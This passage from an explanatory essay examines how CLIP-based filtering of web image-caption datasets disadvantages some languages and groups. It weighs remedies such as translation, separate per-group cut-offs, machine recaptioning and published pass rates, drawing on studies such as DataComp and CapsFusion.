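Translation helps some languages more than others. Nguyen and colleagues translated a sample of captions into English and back, then scored how similar the results were to the originals, with 1 meaning the same meaning. Norwegian, Bengali and Russian scored between 0.84 and 0.88, but Marathi scored 0.27, Latvian 0.23 and Chechen 0.06. After translation, the filtered set had more captions from European languages than from African ones.

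Some of the low scores may come from language-detection errors. The software labelled a Chinese caption as German and the English caption "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese. It also labelled a Romanian advertisement for a double bed as Catalan, and the translation began "Bedroom floor" and described the product as "married".

Few of the added captions were in African languages, yet photographs from Africa had the largest gain on GeoDE, 5.5 points compared with an average of 4.2. The paper doesn't explain why. More varied pictures may help a model recognize unfamiliar kitchens and stoves, wherever the added pictures come from.

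Translation requires running another model on every caption in the pool, including captions the filter will later reject. A model trained only on the translations also won't learn words in the original languages, such as the Finnish word for ferry. Training on both the original and translated captions avoids some of this loss and gave the best results.

### A separate cut-off for each group

The most direct way to equalise pass rates is to rank the pairs in each group separately and keep the same share from each group. Whether this improves the data depends on why the rates differed.

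Suppose a pool has 1,000 English pairs and 1,000 Norwegian ones, and a cut-off of 0.24 keeps 400 and 200 of them. Raising the English cut-off to 0.25 and lowering the Norwegian one to 0.22 would keep 300 of each. This removes 100 English pairs, 75 of which have texts that fit their images, and adds 100 Norwegian ones. If the filter had underrated Norwegian, perhaps 80 of the added texts fit. If Norwegian sites have worse alt text, perhaps only 30 do. All the numbers are invented:

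| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs, filter underrates Norwegian | Separate cut-offs, Norwegian alt text is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pairs kept | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Norwegian pairs kept | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Texts that fit their images | 500 | 505 | 455 |
| Share that fit | 83% | 84% | 76% |

The pass rates are identical in the last two columns, so a developer can't use them to tell which situation applies. The developer could find out with little effort by having Norwegian speakers read a hundred of the pairs that score between 0.22 and 0.24.

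The possible loss of accuracy depends on how many pairs have to change. In the audit by Hong and colleagues, the filter kept about 2,970 of 11,000 faces. Equalising the pass rates for men and women would replace only about 100 of those (3%), but equalising them for English and all other languages would replace about 21% of the filtered set. Accuracy is likely to fall somewhat if the replacements are noisier. When Nguyen and colleagues lowered the cut-off for the whole pool, keeping 40% of the original pairs instead of 20%, ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.6% to 26.7%.

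Separate cut-offs also require a group label for every pair. Software that labels languages makes mistakes like those above, but labelling people is worse because a developer would have to run face analysis on billions of photographs and store guesses about gender, age or race that the people in them never agreed to. Equal rates for men and women could also hide a gap between older men and older women, and dividing the data further would add labelling errors. For languages, translation or a better multilingual filter addresses the cause more directly.

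### Letting a model write the captions

When a picture's alt text is "Image Not Found", a developer can have a model write a new caption instead of discarding the picture. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues tested this on DataComp's pools in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023), mainly with the captioning model BLIP2. Their best method kept the original captions of the pairs with the highest match scores and gave the other images new captions. It then scored the new pairs and removed any below the cut-off used for the original pairs.

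On the pool of 128 million pairs, this method beat DataComp's best filter by 2% on ImageNet and 4% on average over 38 tasks. It also roughly doubled performance on matching photographs with captions. The ImageNet gain shrank on larger pools, but the gain in matching remained significant.

The researchers also point out that a captioning model could make images without alt text usable, which none of the other remedies can do.

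Each new caption is more descriptive, but the captions are more alike. Training the captioning model further on MS COCO's captioned photographs made them even more alike. In a million captions from BLIP2, the extra training reduced the number of distinct three-word sequences from 2.7 million to 2.0 million. The ImageNet accuracy of a model trained on the captions fell from 28.1% to 22.7%, although the model got better at matching photographs with captions.

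When a model rewrites a caption, names are the most obvious loss. The caption "The *Marit* on her last crossing before the bridge opened" might become "a red ferry on the water", which describes the picture better but removes everything the picture can't show. *CapsFusion* (2023) reports that a model trained on machine-written captions could produce only generic concepts, whereas models trained on the original captions or a combination of the two had strong knowledge of the world. Its method uses a language model to merge the two captions, taking the facts from the original and the sentence structure from the new one. The result might be "The red ferry *Marit* on her last crossing before the bridge opened". Merging works only if the original caption contains facts worth keeping.

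The 2024 translation study compared the two remedies on the same images. When captions generated by BLIP2 replaced the translated ones, ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3% and accuracy on GeoDE's worst region fell from 70.9% to 69.6%, but the score for matching images and text rose from 29.6% to 35.0%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that BLIP2 had trained on relatively little multilingual data and may have struggled with these images. Captioning models are much more capable today, so the drops in accuracy may be smaller.

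### Why recaptioning increases dependence on earlier models

In the 2023 experiments, CLIP influenced the new captions at several stages. BLIP2's training data included LAION-400M, which OpenAI's CLIP had filtered. CLIP's match score then determined which original captions to keep and which new ones to accept. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a CLIP-based score predicted a captioning model's usefulness better than the usual comparison with human captions did.

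A gap in a filter's knowledge mostly leads to missing data, but the same gap in a captioning model can add wrong data. For example, a captioning model that doesn't recognise a guide cane might write "man with a walking stick". A CLIP filter with the same weakness would give this caption a high match score, so the pair would pass the filter and the next model would learn the mistake.

Keeping good original alt text alongside the new captions offers some protection against the filter's bias, because the alt text's errors tend to differ from the filter model's. Some recent image generators were trained on such a mix. But if the developer keeps only originals with high match scores, the names and languages that CLIP doesn't know will still disappear from the data.

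Captions about people need particular care. Many of the screen reader users interviewed about descriptions of race and gender had been misdescribed by others, and a captioning model could repeat the same kind of wrong guess across millions of pictures. A developer can tell the model not to guess, but then fewer captions will mention race or gender.

### Publishing pass rates

A dataset's makers already have a match score for every pair, so they could publish a table of pass rates at little extra cost. They would need group labels only for a random sample. The results from Hong and colleagues show what such a table might look like. The margins are 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes:

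| Group | Pairs in sample | Pass rate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English texts | 35,500 | 48% | ±0.5 |
| Texts in other languages | 64,500 | about 20% | ±0.3 |
| Male faces | about 6,460 | 28.6% | ±1.1 |
| Female faces | about 4,540 | 24.8% | ±1.3 |
| Female faces aged 60–69 | 54 | 22% | ±11 |

The last row shows why the table should include sample sizes. The makers would need about 16,000 pairs from each group to measure the difference between two groups' pass rates to within one percentage point when both rates are near 30%.

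The most useful addition would be the share of rejected texts that fit their images. If people checked 400 rejected pairs from each group, the dataset's makers could estimate each group's share to within about 5 percentage points. They would need a different filter if a group's share were high, and new captions if it were low.

Outsiders can calculate pass rates for DataComp, which released its unfiltered pool, but not for LAION's datasets. MetaCLIP provides part of the necessary information by publishing the number of matches for each entry on its list. From these counts and the cap of 20,000 per entry, anyone can calculate the chance that a word gives a caption of being selected. "Queer" guarantees selection because it has no more than 20,000 matches, while "Tokyo", with 713,000, alone gives a caption a 2.8% chance. The counts don't show who appears in the pictures, so an audit of faces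 would still require the images.
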